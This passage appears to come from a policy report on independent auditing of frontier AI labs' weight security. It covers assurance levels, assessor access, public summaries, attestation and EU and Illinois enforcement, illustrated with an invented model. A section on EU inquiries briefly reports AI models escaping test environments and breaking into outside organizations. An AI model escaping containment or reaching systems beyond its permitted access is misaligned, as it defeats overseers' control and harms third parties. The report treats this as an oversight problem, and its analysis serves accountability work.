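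| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independently selected teams, surprise inspections, checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including selective disclosure | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assumed large investments starting soon.

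At AAL-1, auditors rely mostly on what the lab tells them. At AAL-2, they base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but still assume that the lab isn't deceiving them and that the areas they sample are typical. At AAL-3, they can look anywhere, and someone other than the lab has to pay them. At AAL-4, the audit is supposed to convince even a rival government that expects the lab to cheat.

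Suppose the lab has a seventh copy of Model M that isn't on its inventory. An AAL-1 auditor would probably accept the inventory. An AAL-2 auditor might find the copy by comparing the inventory with a sample of storage records, and an AAL-3 auditor could search all the records. None of them could easily rule out a copy that an employee had carried out of the building. Brundage and colleagues use weights on a USB stick to show how hard it is to prove that nothing is missing.

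"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. For weights, AAL-1 seems too low even as a minimum, because it can't detect gaps between documents and practice, such as a backup folder that anyone can open.

### How the forecasts look in late 2026

The AAL-2 forecast now looks optimistic. It depended on investment in standard methods and in ways to protect companies' secrets during audits. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for a rigorous audit. No leading lab seems to have announced a completed AAL-2 audit, although a lab could have had one privately. The forecast was also about when these audits would become possible, so a shortage of customers wouldn't prove it wrong.

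Labs may offer more access than auditors are ready to use. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and could publish what they found. That access would be close to AAL-3. But Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless as none if auditors can't talk to staff. He and the law professor Lilian Edwards also worry that evaluators who work and socialize with a lab's staff would become reluctant to criticize the lab. US regulators already station inspectors inside nuclear plants and the largest financial institutions, so the arrangement can work. Rotating the evaluators and letting someone other than the lab decide who stays would reduce the risk.

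Early 2027 is only weeks away, and AAL-3 needs a source of funding that doesn't yet exist. Brundage and colleagues had hoped for progress on this by the end of 2026, but so far there are mostly proposals. AAL-4 also depends on hardware that can't yet handle the largest models, so late 2027 looks unlikely. Rapid AI progress could help, since AI systems are getting better at writing the mathematical proofs of correctness that such hardware and software will need.

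### Where NIST's procedures fit on the scale

Brundage and colleagues don't rate NIST's procedures, so the placements here are inferences from their definitions, and they apply only to evidence about weight security. A full AAL audit also covers how the company's models behave and how it makes decisions, so a lab that called itself "AAL-2" because of a good security assessment would be claiming more than the assessment covered.

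An SP 800-53A assessment by the lab's own staff does not qualify for any AAL, even if it meets NIST's rule on independence. A three-week assessment of one cluster by an outside firm, based mostly on reading documents, is roughly AAL-1. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, acknowledges a similar weakness in reviews of safety documents, which show what a company intended to build rather than how it operates.

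The assessment could support the security part of an AAL-2 audit if the firm spends several months on it, covers all six places that hold Model M, tests the controls and interviews people across the lab. Even then, the assessment would fall short of AAL-3, because the lab sets the boundary and approves the plan, so the assessors aren't free to investigate everything they find suspicious.

An SP 800-137 monitoring program isn't an audit, so it doesn't get a level either. It can supply some of the monitoring that an AAL-2 audit needs. It could support AAL-3 only if outside auditors verified the sensors themselves and saw the results continuously, which goes well beyond what NIST asks for. A review under SP 800-137A would probably count as AAL-1 if an outsider did it, because it relies mostly on documents, reports and interviews.

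### Letting assessors in without helping a thief

An assessor's login to the weight cluster is another account that a thief could steal. Hurel and colleagues list seven kinds of risk from giving outside evaluators access, including theft of the model, stolen credentials, accidental exposure, and access that continues after the work ends. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in emphasizing these risks, but the 39 experts who contributed included evaluators who want more access.

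Security assessors usually don't need to examine the weights themselves, though evaluators who study how a model behaves may. Security assessors can test permissions with a dummy file and measure outgoing traffic without knowing what it contains. The lab can give them accounts that can read settings but not weights, and close those accounts on a fixed date. These limits follow the need-to-know and time-bound access principles that Hurel and colleagues recommend.

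The assessors' notes are more dangerous than their login accounts. A firm that audits six labs could hold a list of weaknesses at all of them, which would make it a better target than any single lab. The notes should therefore stay at the lab, on monitored computers supplied by the lab. But the lab shouldn't be able to read or change the notes, so the assessors need their own encryption keys. The lab can also divide the work so that the person who studies the building's locks never sees the network design.

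Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, consider on-site work the best way to examine the inside of a model, but not yet feasible. On-site work should be easier for a security assessment, because assessors need a room, read-only accounts and time with staff more than they need computing power.

Labs can also use security as an excuse to hide problems. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors are already allowed to do. If the lab won't let anyone see one of the six places, the assessor should state this in the report, and the report shouldn't be used to support a claim about all six.

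### Between the full report and the word "passed"

A full report on Model M might name the server that bypasses the bandwidth cap and the account that can read the backups. Publishing it before the lab fixes these weaknesses would show thieves how to steal the weights. But if the lab publishes only the word "passed", readers can't tell whether the assessor investigated for two years or spent an afternoon on paperwork.

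A lab can give outsiders most of what they need without revealing where its faults are or how to exploit them, which is what a thief wants to know. An insurer, for example, can learn a lot from how many faults there are, how serious they are and how long they have been open. The lab can therefore publish these figures and withhold the descriptions.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board, relevant executives and sometimes regulators. Other government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and everyone else a standard summary. An insurer about to risk $50 million probably needs more than the summary. It could send a specialist to read the full report at the lab and report back an opinion without taking a copy.

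The lab shouldn't make the final decision on redactions. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding just because it was unfavorable. Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be "political and commercial". The assessors can check these decisions by reading the full and redacted versions and stating publicly whether the redacted one is fair. METR has done something like this with a developer's safety document. If the assessors and the lab disagree, an arbitrator can decide.

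### A minimum public summary

Here is what a summary for Model M might contain. The details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The evidence supports the lab's claim of March 1, 2027, except as noted under "Exclusions". |
| Scope | All known copies of Model M's weights, in six places. Assessors compared the inventory with storage and transfer records and found no others. |
| Attacker assumed | Ten experienced professionals with $1 million, six months and no help from insiders. |
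| Methods and depth | Comprehensive tests of access to the weights and of outgoing traffic; focused checks of other controls. A script checked all 400 accounts. |
| Attack test | Three testers, twelve weeks, starting with an ordinary research account. They reached a marker file in one place. Staff noticed after nine days. The testers never got data out faster than 240 kilobits per second. The lab closed the route, and a retest failed. |
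| Exclusions | Insiders at the lab and its cloud partner. For the partner's building, assessors relied on another firm's report from October 2026. |
| Unresolved findings | Critical: 0. High: 1, open for 41 days. Moderate: 7, the oldest open for 96 days. Low: 19. Accepted risks: 3. Could not assess: 4. |
| Assessor and payer | The firm's name. The lab chose it and paid $900,000, or 8 percent of the firm's yearly fees. The firm did no other work for the lab in the past three years. |
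| Other tests | The lab began two other outside tests in the past year and stopped one early. |
| Expiry | September 1, 2027, or sooner if the lab adds a location, raises the bandwidth cap, lets an unapproved account read the weights, or has a monitoring gap of more than an hour. |
| Assessor's statement | "We have read the full report, and this summary is fair." |

This gives an insurer much better reasons to believe the claim than "passed" does, even though it looks worse, because it shows that testers reached a file and the cap still held. It also lets readers compare the number of testers and the time they had with those of the attacker in the claim.

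A thief who read the summary would learn that the lab has one serious open fault, but not where it is. Any experienced thief would already assume that about a large company. The summary also reveals that the claim excludes insiders, which might encourage thieves to bribe them. But Anthropic already publishes a similar exclusion, and if the lab left it out, customers would think the claim covered insiders.

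It would be better to set a publication date for the summary in advance, perhaps 30 days after the assessors finish, than to let the lab delay publication until it has repaired everything. This gives the lab time for urgent repairs without letting it wait for a flattering moment. A regulator should hear about critical faults immediately.

A lab that published this much could look worse than a competitor that published less, so labs will be more willing to use the format if insurers or regulators ask all of them for it.

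### What hardware attestation can prove

Hardware attestation, a report signed by a chip, can give outsiders some facts about a computer without an assessor having to describe them. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software the machine loads. An outsider sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number together with the hash. The random number stops the lab from replaying an old answer. The outsider then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and compares the hash with the hash of a program that assessors have already examined.

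Suppose the lab encrypts every copy of Model M and releases the decryption key only to chips that pass this check. An outsider could then confirm that the machines using the weights run the approved software, without seeing the weights or the network. A thief who copied the encrypted file from a backup disk couldn't use it without the key. This general approach is called confidential computing, and the experts who ranked priorities for Gekker and colleagues put it fourth in importance.

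Attestation can't show that the approved software has no flaws, since a program with a serious bug still has a valid hash. It also can't show that the lab has listed every copy of the weights. Only machines that take part produce statements, so a forgotten, unencrypted checkpoint on an old server would never appear. Attestation doesn't reveal whether an authorized engineer is working for someone else, either.

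There are technical limits too. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting that the research organization FAR.AI co-hosted, explains that outsiders have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, including how those companies manage their keys. Current chips also offer little protection against sophisticated physical attacks, so they need enclosures that block or at least record tampering. And the technology isn't yet practical for running or training the most powerful models at scale when their weights fill several terabytes. Model M might be too large at its full two terabytes, but its half-terabyte compressed version might be small enough.

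Attestation is therefore more useful against a criminal gang that breaks in over the network than against a state that can get into the building or the chip supply chain. The claim about Model M concerns such a gang, but the lab would still need assessors to look for other copies and inspect the buildings.

The workshop also covered ways to prove which model produced an answer. One is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that shows a calculation was done correctly but doesn't reveal the data behind it. Such proofs used to take many orders of magnitude longer than the calculation itself, but researchers have been narrowing the gap. Another way is to repeat a sample of the calculations and compare the results. Anthropic has promised a prototype that ties a model's answers to a particular set of weights. This would help customers confirm that they are using the model auditors examined.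 It wouldn't reveal a theft, because a thief running a stolen copy would have no reason to attach a proof.

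## Using the results to hold developers to their commitments

A customer who reads the summary for Model M can decide not to buy, and an insurer can charge more. Some regulators can order repairs or impose fines. All of them need reliable findings, but outsiders have access to very few about how well the leading labs protect their weights.

### What outsiders have checked

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly available products. Assessors limited to these sources can learn whether a chatbot gives dangerous answers, but not who can copy its weights. When a lab does let assessors see private information, it usually negotiates a contract with them whose terms rarely become public, and it can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

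Brundage and colleagues placed the best current practice at AAL-1, a level at which assessors can miss a gap between a lab's documents and what its staff do. So probably no one had yet published a thorough outside test of a leading lab's weight security, though some labs may have had private ones.

| Check | Who does it | Criteria | What outsiders can usually read | Does it cover weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
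| Tests of models | Government institutes and specialist evaluators | What the model can do and how it behaves | Some results | No |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm | The profession's criteria, applied to controls the company describes | The full report, after signing a confidentiality agreement | Only on systems the company included |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body | An international standard for managing information security | The certificate and its scope | Only within that scope |
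| FedRAMP approval | An independent assessor and the US government | The government's rules for cloud services | A listing of approved services | At most, the copies that run the approved service |
| Private attack test | Firms such as Irregular, for labs it doesn't name | Whatever the contract specifies | Usually nothing | Possibly |
| List of ten controls in Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic | Anthropic's own | The list, with its caveats redacted | Yes, but no outsider's verdict comes with it |

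OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer business customers SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates, mainly covering the products those customers use. Running a model requires a copy of its weights, so the assessors may well have examined servers that hold one. But a model like Model M, which no customer uses, could be outside the scope of these assessments.

FedRAMP approvals need the same care. US agencies have been able to use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's and Google's approved clouds. In that arrangement, the approval covers the cloud company's service, so an agency can't infer from it how Anthropic guards its own copies of the weights.

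Labs also mention standards in their safety frameworks. According to Mitch and colleagues, the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft together draw on SP 800-53, SOC 2, RAND's security levels and several other sources. These references show which criteria the companies had in mind, but not that anyone checked the protection of the weights against them.

### From a finding to a consequence

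If an assessor finds a seventh copy of Model M on an old server, the lab might delete it that afternoon or argue about it for a year. Mitch and colleagues studied what makes companies comply with US programs that impose security rules on nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health care providers, electric utilities and other businesses. They found that four elements matter: an overseer with enough authority and staff, clear requirements, a way to verify that companies meet them, and penalties or lost benefits for those that don't. When a program was weak in one of these, more companies left gaps in their security.

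The authority to enforce standards can be missing from the start or expire later. For years an industry group ran voluntary standards for the electric grid, and some utilities didn't fully follow them. Congress gave the group enforcement powers in 2005. The government can no longer enforce its security program for high-risk chemical facilities, because the program's legal authority expired in 2023.

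A regulator with legal powers can still have too few staff to use them. The federal office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 and at one point had 60. The rules cover more than a million organizations, or roughly 17,000 for each of those 60 investigators. Leading AI labs would be easier to oversee because there are so few of them, though a regulator would have to outbid them for people who understand their systems.

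The requirements can specify either safeguards or results. The chemical program set 18 security goals and let each facility write its own plan, which officials then reviewed. A lab does something similar when it names an attacker and lists the controls it currently relies on. This approach suits companies that differ from one another, but it depends on reviewers who can recognize a bad plan. The program also went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, which some facilities no longer found relevant.

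The evidence on verification is the most useful for AI labs, because it shows what happens when companies assess their own security. Health regulators relied mainly on self-assessments in the early years, then found widespread noncompliance when they began auditing a sample of organizations. The Pentagon also let contractors vouch for their own security until audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It now requires outside assessments for many of them.

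Penalties range from fines to the loss of a license, which would shut a nuclear plant. Health regulators also publish a list of large data breaches, known in the industry as the "wall of shame". Overseers use the harshest penalties sparingly and usually start by asking for a repair plan. This is sensible for most faults, but when a copy of the weights is exposed, a regulator should also make the lab take it offline immediately, because a repair plan doesn't help once someone has obtained the weights.

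These lessons are mostly about whether companies follow rules. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on actual security to tell which programs protect best. Their proposals for AI reflect that uncertainty and range from voluntary cooperation to a mandatory federal regime with inspections and government penetration tests. The researchers expect the mandatory regime to provide the most security and burden companies the most.

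### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The Act requires developers of the most capable models, which it classifies as having systemic risk, to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Commission can therefore ask developers directly about how they protect weights, although what counts as "adequate" is open to dispute.

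The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out its detailed powers. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand access to the source code, the weights and the machines that host them. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, but it can include everything the developer's own employees can access, and more. The Commission can also send independent experts. When choosing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

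A company that refuses access risks a fine under the European Commission's *Article 92*, which creates this power. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. In an emergency, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. That measure would not protect Model M, which isn't on the market and could still be stolen from a research cluster.

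These are strong powers, but the Commission has them for evaluating models. It isn't clear that it could use them to have assessors search a lab's whole network for forgotten copies of the weights.

So far the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has mostly asked questions. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers in the EU and saw the process from their side. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that cybersecurity was among the subjects.

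The AI Office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. Over the summer, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organizations.

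*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. As of December 6, the European Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

These inquiries have some bearing on weight security, although they aren't about stolen weights. A lab limits outgoing connections both to contain agents and to stop files from leaving, and those limits failed in the test environments. The Commission could usefully ask whether the same limits also protect the weights.

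The legal dispute may matter more. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. If the exemption is broad, a lab could argue that the security of an unreleased model like Model M is outside the Commission's authority, even though a thief might want that model most.

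### What US authorities can see

The US government can best hold a company to its security claims when it is the company's customer. It can make a contractor pay for false claims, as it did with MORSECORP, and it can withdraw its approval of a cloud service. Six companies agreed in the September accord to have an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord is voluntary.

California, New York and Illinois have laws specifically about frontier AI, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as built on the same template. Only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, and that duty doesn't begin until January 1, 2028. So none of the three states currently requires a lab to have its weight security audited. The European Commission can send experts to investigate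 a lab, but this power doesn't amount to a yearly audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will apply the audit to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights, and the auditor will check whether they have substantially complied with it. A lab that promises little about weights can therefore pass that part of the audit easily, so the audit is a better test of security when the framework makes a specific commitment, such as "protected against OC3".

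The auditor gets whatever access is reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law lets the lab redact even the version those officials ask to see. It also exempts any unredacted reports they hold from public records requests, so legislators presumably expected the officials to receive some.

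Illinois requires labs to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. But both states count a theft of weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury.

The penalties are also modest. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue and a fifteenth of what the EU could fine it. Such a company would probably worry more about bad publicity than about the penalty.

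Employees may tell officials things that an audit misses. For example, someone on the research team is more likely than any inspector to know about an extra copy of the weights. The Illinois law strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers, and the AI Office has opened a reporting tool for them.

### Testing one claim from start to finish

Suppose the lab behind Model M announces, "Our weights are protected against OC3." This is much broader than its original claim. RAND's OC3 class includes an employee with real access, whom the original claim excluded, and "our weights" could mean every model the lab has. When assessors ask, the lab says that it means only Model M and that it stands by the rest of the announcement.

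They should gather the evidence in an order that lets a cheap check end the inquiry before an expensive one begins:

1. Agree on the wording, the date and what would refute the claim, before anybody sees a result.
2. Ask for records of past incidents and every earlier test, including any the lab stopped early. One known theft by an attacker of this class would settle the matter.
3. Find all the copies by comparing the inventory with storage and transfer records.
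4. Assess the controls on each copy. For outside attackers, these include logins and the cap on outgoing data. For insiders, they include background checks, limits on portable drives, and whether one person can decrypt the weights alone.
5. Attack the system twice, once with a team imitating outside professionals and once with a tester who has the access of a bribed engineer.
6. Check that the results still hold, using the monitoring data, retests and planted events since the attack.

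| Verdict | Outside professionals | Insider |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Testers with a fair head start couldn't have removed the file in six months, and assessors confirmed the limits that stopped them | The tester couldn't get a usable copy out by network or by drive, and nobody can approve a copy alone |
| Broken | Testers got the file out, or sent data fast enough to finish within six months | The tester left with a usable copy |
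| Undetermined | Assessors couldn't inspect one of the places, the testers ran out of time while still advancing, or the monitoring has a long gap | Nobody tested this |

A seventh copy of the weights would refute the original claim, which said that only six existed, but not necessarily the new one, because that copy might be well guarded. The verdict on the new claim would be "undetermined" until someone assessed the copy.

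Most of the evidence about outside attackers comes from the lab's public summary. At the testers' top speed of 240 kilobits per second, a thief could have taken about 23 gigabytes in the nine days before staff noticed, less than 5 percent of the compressed file. Taking the whole file would have required 193 days, slightly longer than the six months the attacker was assumed to have. The lab closed the route, and the testers failed when they tried it again.

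The lab has probably met this part of the claim, but only narrowly. A strict reader could still call it undetermined, because the assessors relied on another firm's report for the cloud partner's building.

The verdict on "protected against OC3" is "undetermined" because nobody has tested the lab's defenses against insiders. A claim of protection against a class of attackers is false if any of them would succeed, so the lab's good result against outsiders can't make up for the missing test.

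The lab then commissions the missing test. A tester with an on-call engineer's access copies the half-terabyte marker onto a portable drive and carries it out of the building. The bandwidth cap doesn't prevent this, so the test disproves the lab's claim. The lab can block portable drives, require two people to approve every copy and ask for a retest. If it passes, it can make the claim again from that date, but the original announcement was wrong when the lab made it.

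Whether the lab deserves punishment is a separate question. The Illinois law will forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A lab that had tested for insiders and missed one obscure route might be excused. This lab published a summary that excluded insiders and then made a claim that covered them, so it would struggle to defend the claim as reasonable.

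### The same evidence for a customer, a regulator and a rival

Suppose a customer, a regulator and a foreign government all read the file before the insider test, when the verdict was still "undetermined".

The customer, a bank that uses the lab's chatbot, might reasonably go ahead. It would lose little if someone stole Model M, and the evidence about outside attackers is fairly good. But it has learned that the lab exaggerates, so it should look harder at what the lab promises about customers' data. It could also ask for a contract that requires the lab to tell the bank when a security finding lapses.

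A regulator has to consider everyone a stolen model could hurt, so it should resolve an "undetermined" finding by ordering the insider test, with a deadline, and restricting access to the weights in the meantime. If the lab refuses the test, the regulator can draw conclusions from the refusal. Fining the lab for the finding itself would be unfair unless the lab had a duty to produce the evidence, because "undetermined" isn't proof of a violation.

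A rival government that suspects deception can't even assume that the tests took place as described. In the invented figures used earlier, a red team fails to get the weights from 95 percent of strong labs and 40 percent of weak ones, so a clean result raises confidence that a lab is strong from 50 to 70 percent. If the rival thinks half of all weak labs would fake a clean result, it would expect weak labs to produce one 70 percent of the time (0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40%), and a clean result would raise its confidence only to 58 percent. If it thinks every weak lab would cheat, a clean result wouldn't raise its confidence at all.

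The rival would therefore call even the outsider part of the claim undetermined. It would more readily believe the failed insider test, since a lab has little reason to invent a failure. To accept a favorable result, the rival would need to choose some of the assessors and verify the hardware, which is roughly what AAL-4 requires. The lab has reason to refuse, because the rival's spies may be the attackers it fears most. Assessors from a third country might help, if the two governments can find some they both trust.

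### Cost, delay, leaks and false reassurance

Opponents of mandatory checks can point to the defense industry. Mitch and colleagues report that many small firms, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, find the Pentagon's security requirements a serious barrier, and some avoid defense work because of them. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois mostly avoids this problem, since a $1 million audit costs a covered company at most 0.2 percent of its revenue. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a small lab with a very capable model would escape the audit. It would be better to base the duty on what the model can do and help small labs pay.

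Delay is a harder problem. FedRAMP fell so far behind on approvals that some agencies used uncertified cloud services. An AI lab that had to wait a year for an assessor would be tempted to find a similar way around the rules. Assessors can do much of the work while a model is still in training, and a regulator can let a lab continue under temporary restrictions if the assessors are late. Neither helps if there aren't enough qualified assessors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to train them.

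Rules can also become outdated before officials revise them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that requiring transparency is a better starting point than prescriptive rules, because the technology changes quickly. This is a good argument against a fixed list of controls but a weaker one against audits, because an auditor can check whatever the lab currently says it does, while readers can't check a published statement about a secret network.

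Labs worry that inspectors will leak their secrets, and one EU rule gives them some reason to. The Commission can require a developer to switch off logging that would reveal what its evaluators do. This stops the lab from learning how the evaluators test its model, but if they have access to the weights, a thief using a stolen evaluator login could also go unrecorded. The Commission can do this only as far as the evaluation requires, and it must consider its experts' own security before appointing them. It would be better to send the logs to a custodian, so that the lab can't read them during the evaluation but investigators can if something goes wrong. In Illinois, labs can require auditors to work on site and can restrict their notes.

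The objection about false reassurance has the best evidence. Businesses that accept payment cards have to pass automated security scans, but researchers found that some of the scanners missed known flaws, so businesses with serious weaknesses received certificates. Their customers may have been worse off than if they had been told nothing. A regulator can reduce this risk by secretly testing assessors on systems with planted faults. It can also require labs that advertise a verdict to state its exclusions. This lab would then have had to say that its verdict of protection against OC3 excluded insiders, whom nobody had tested.
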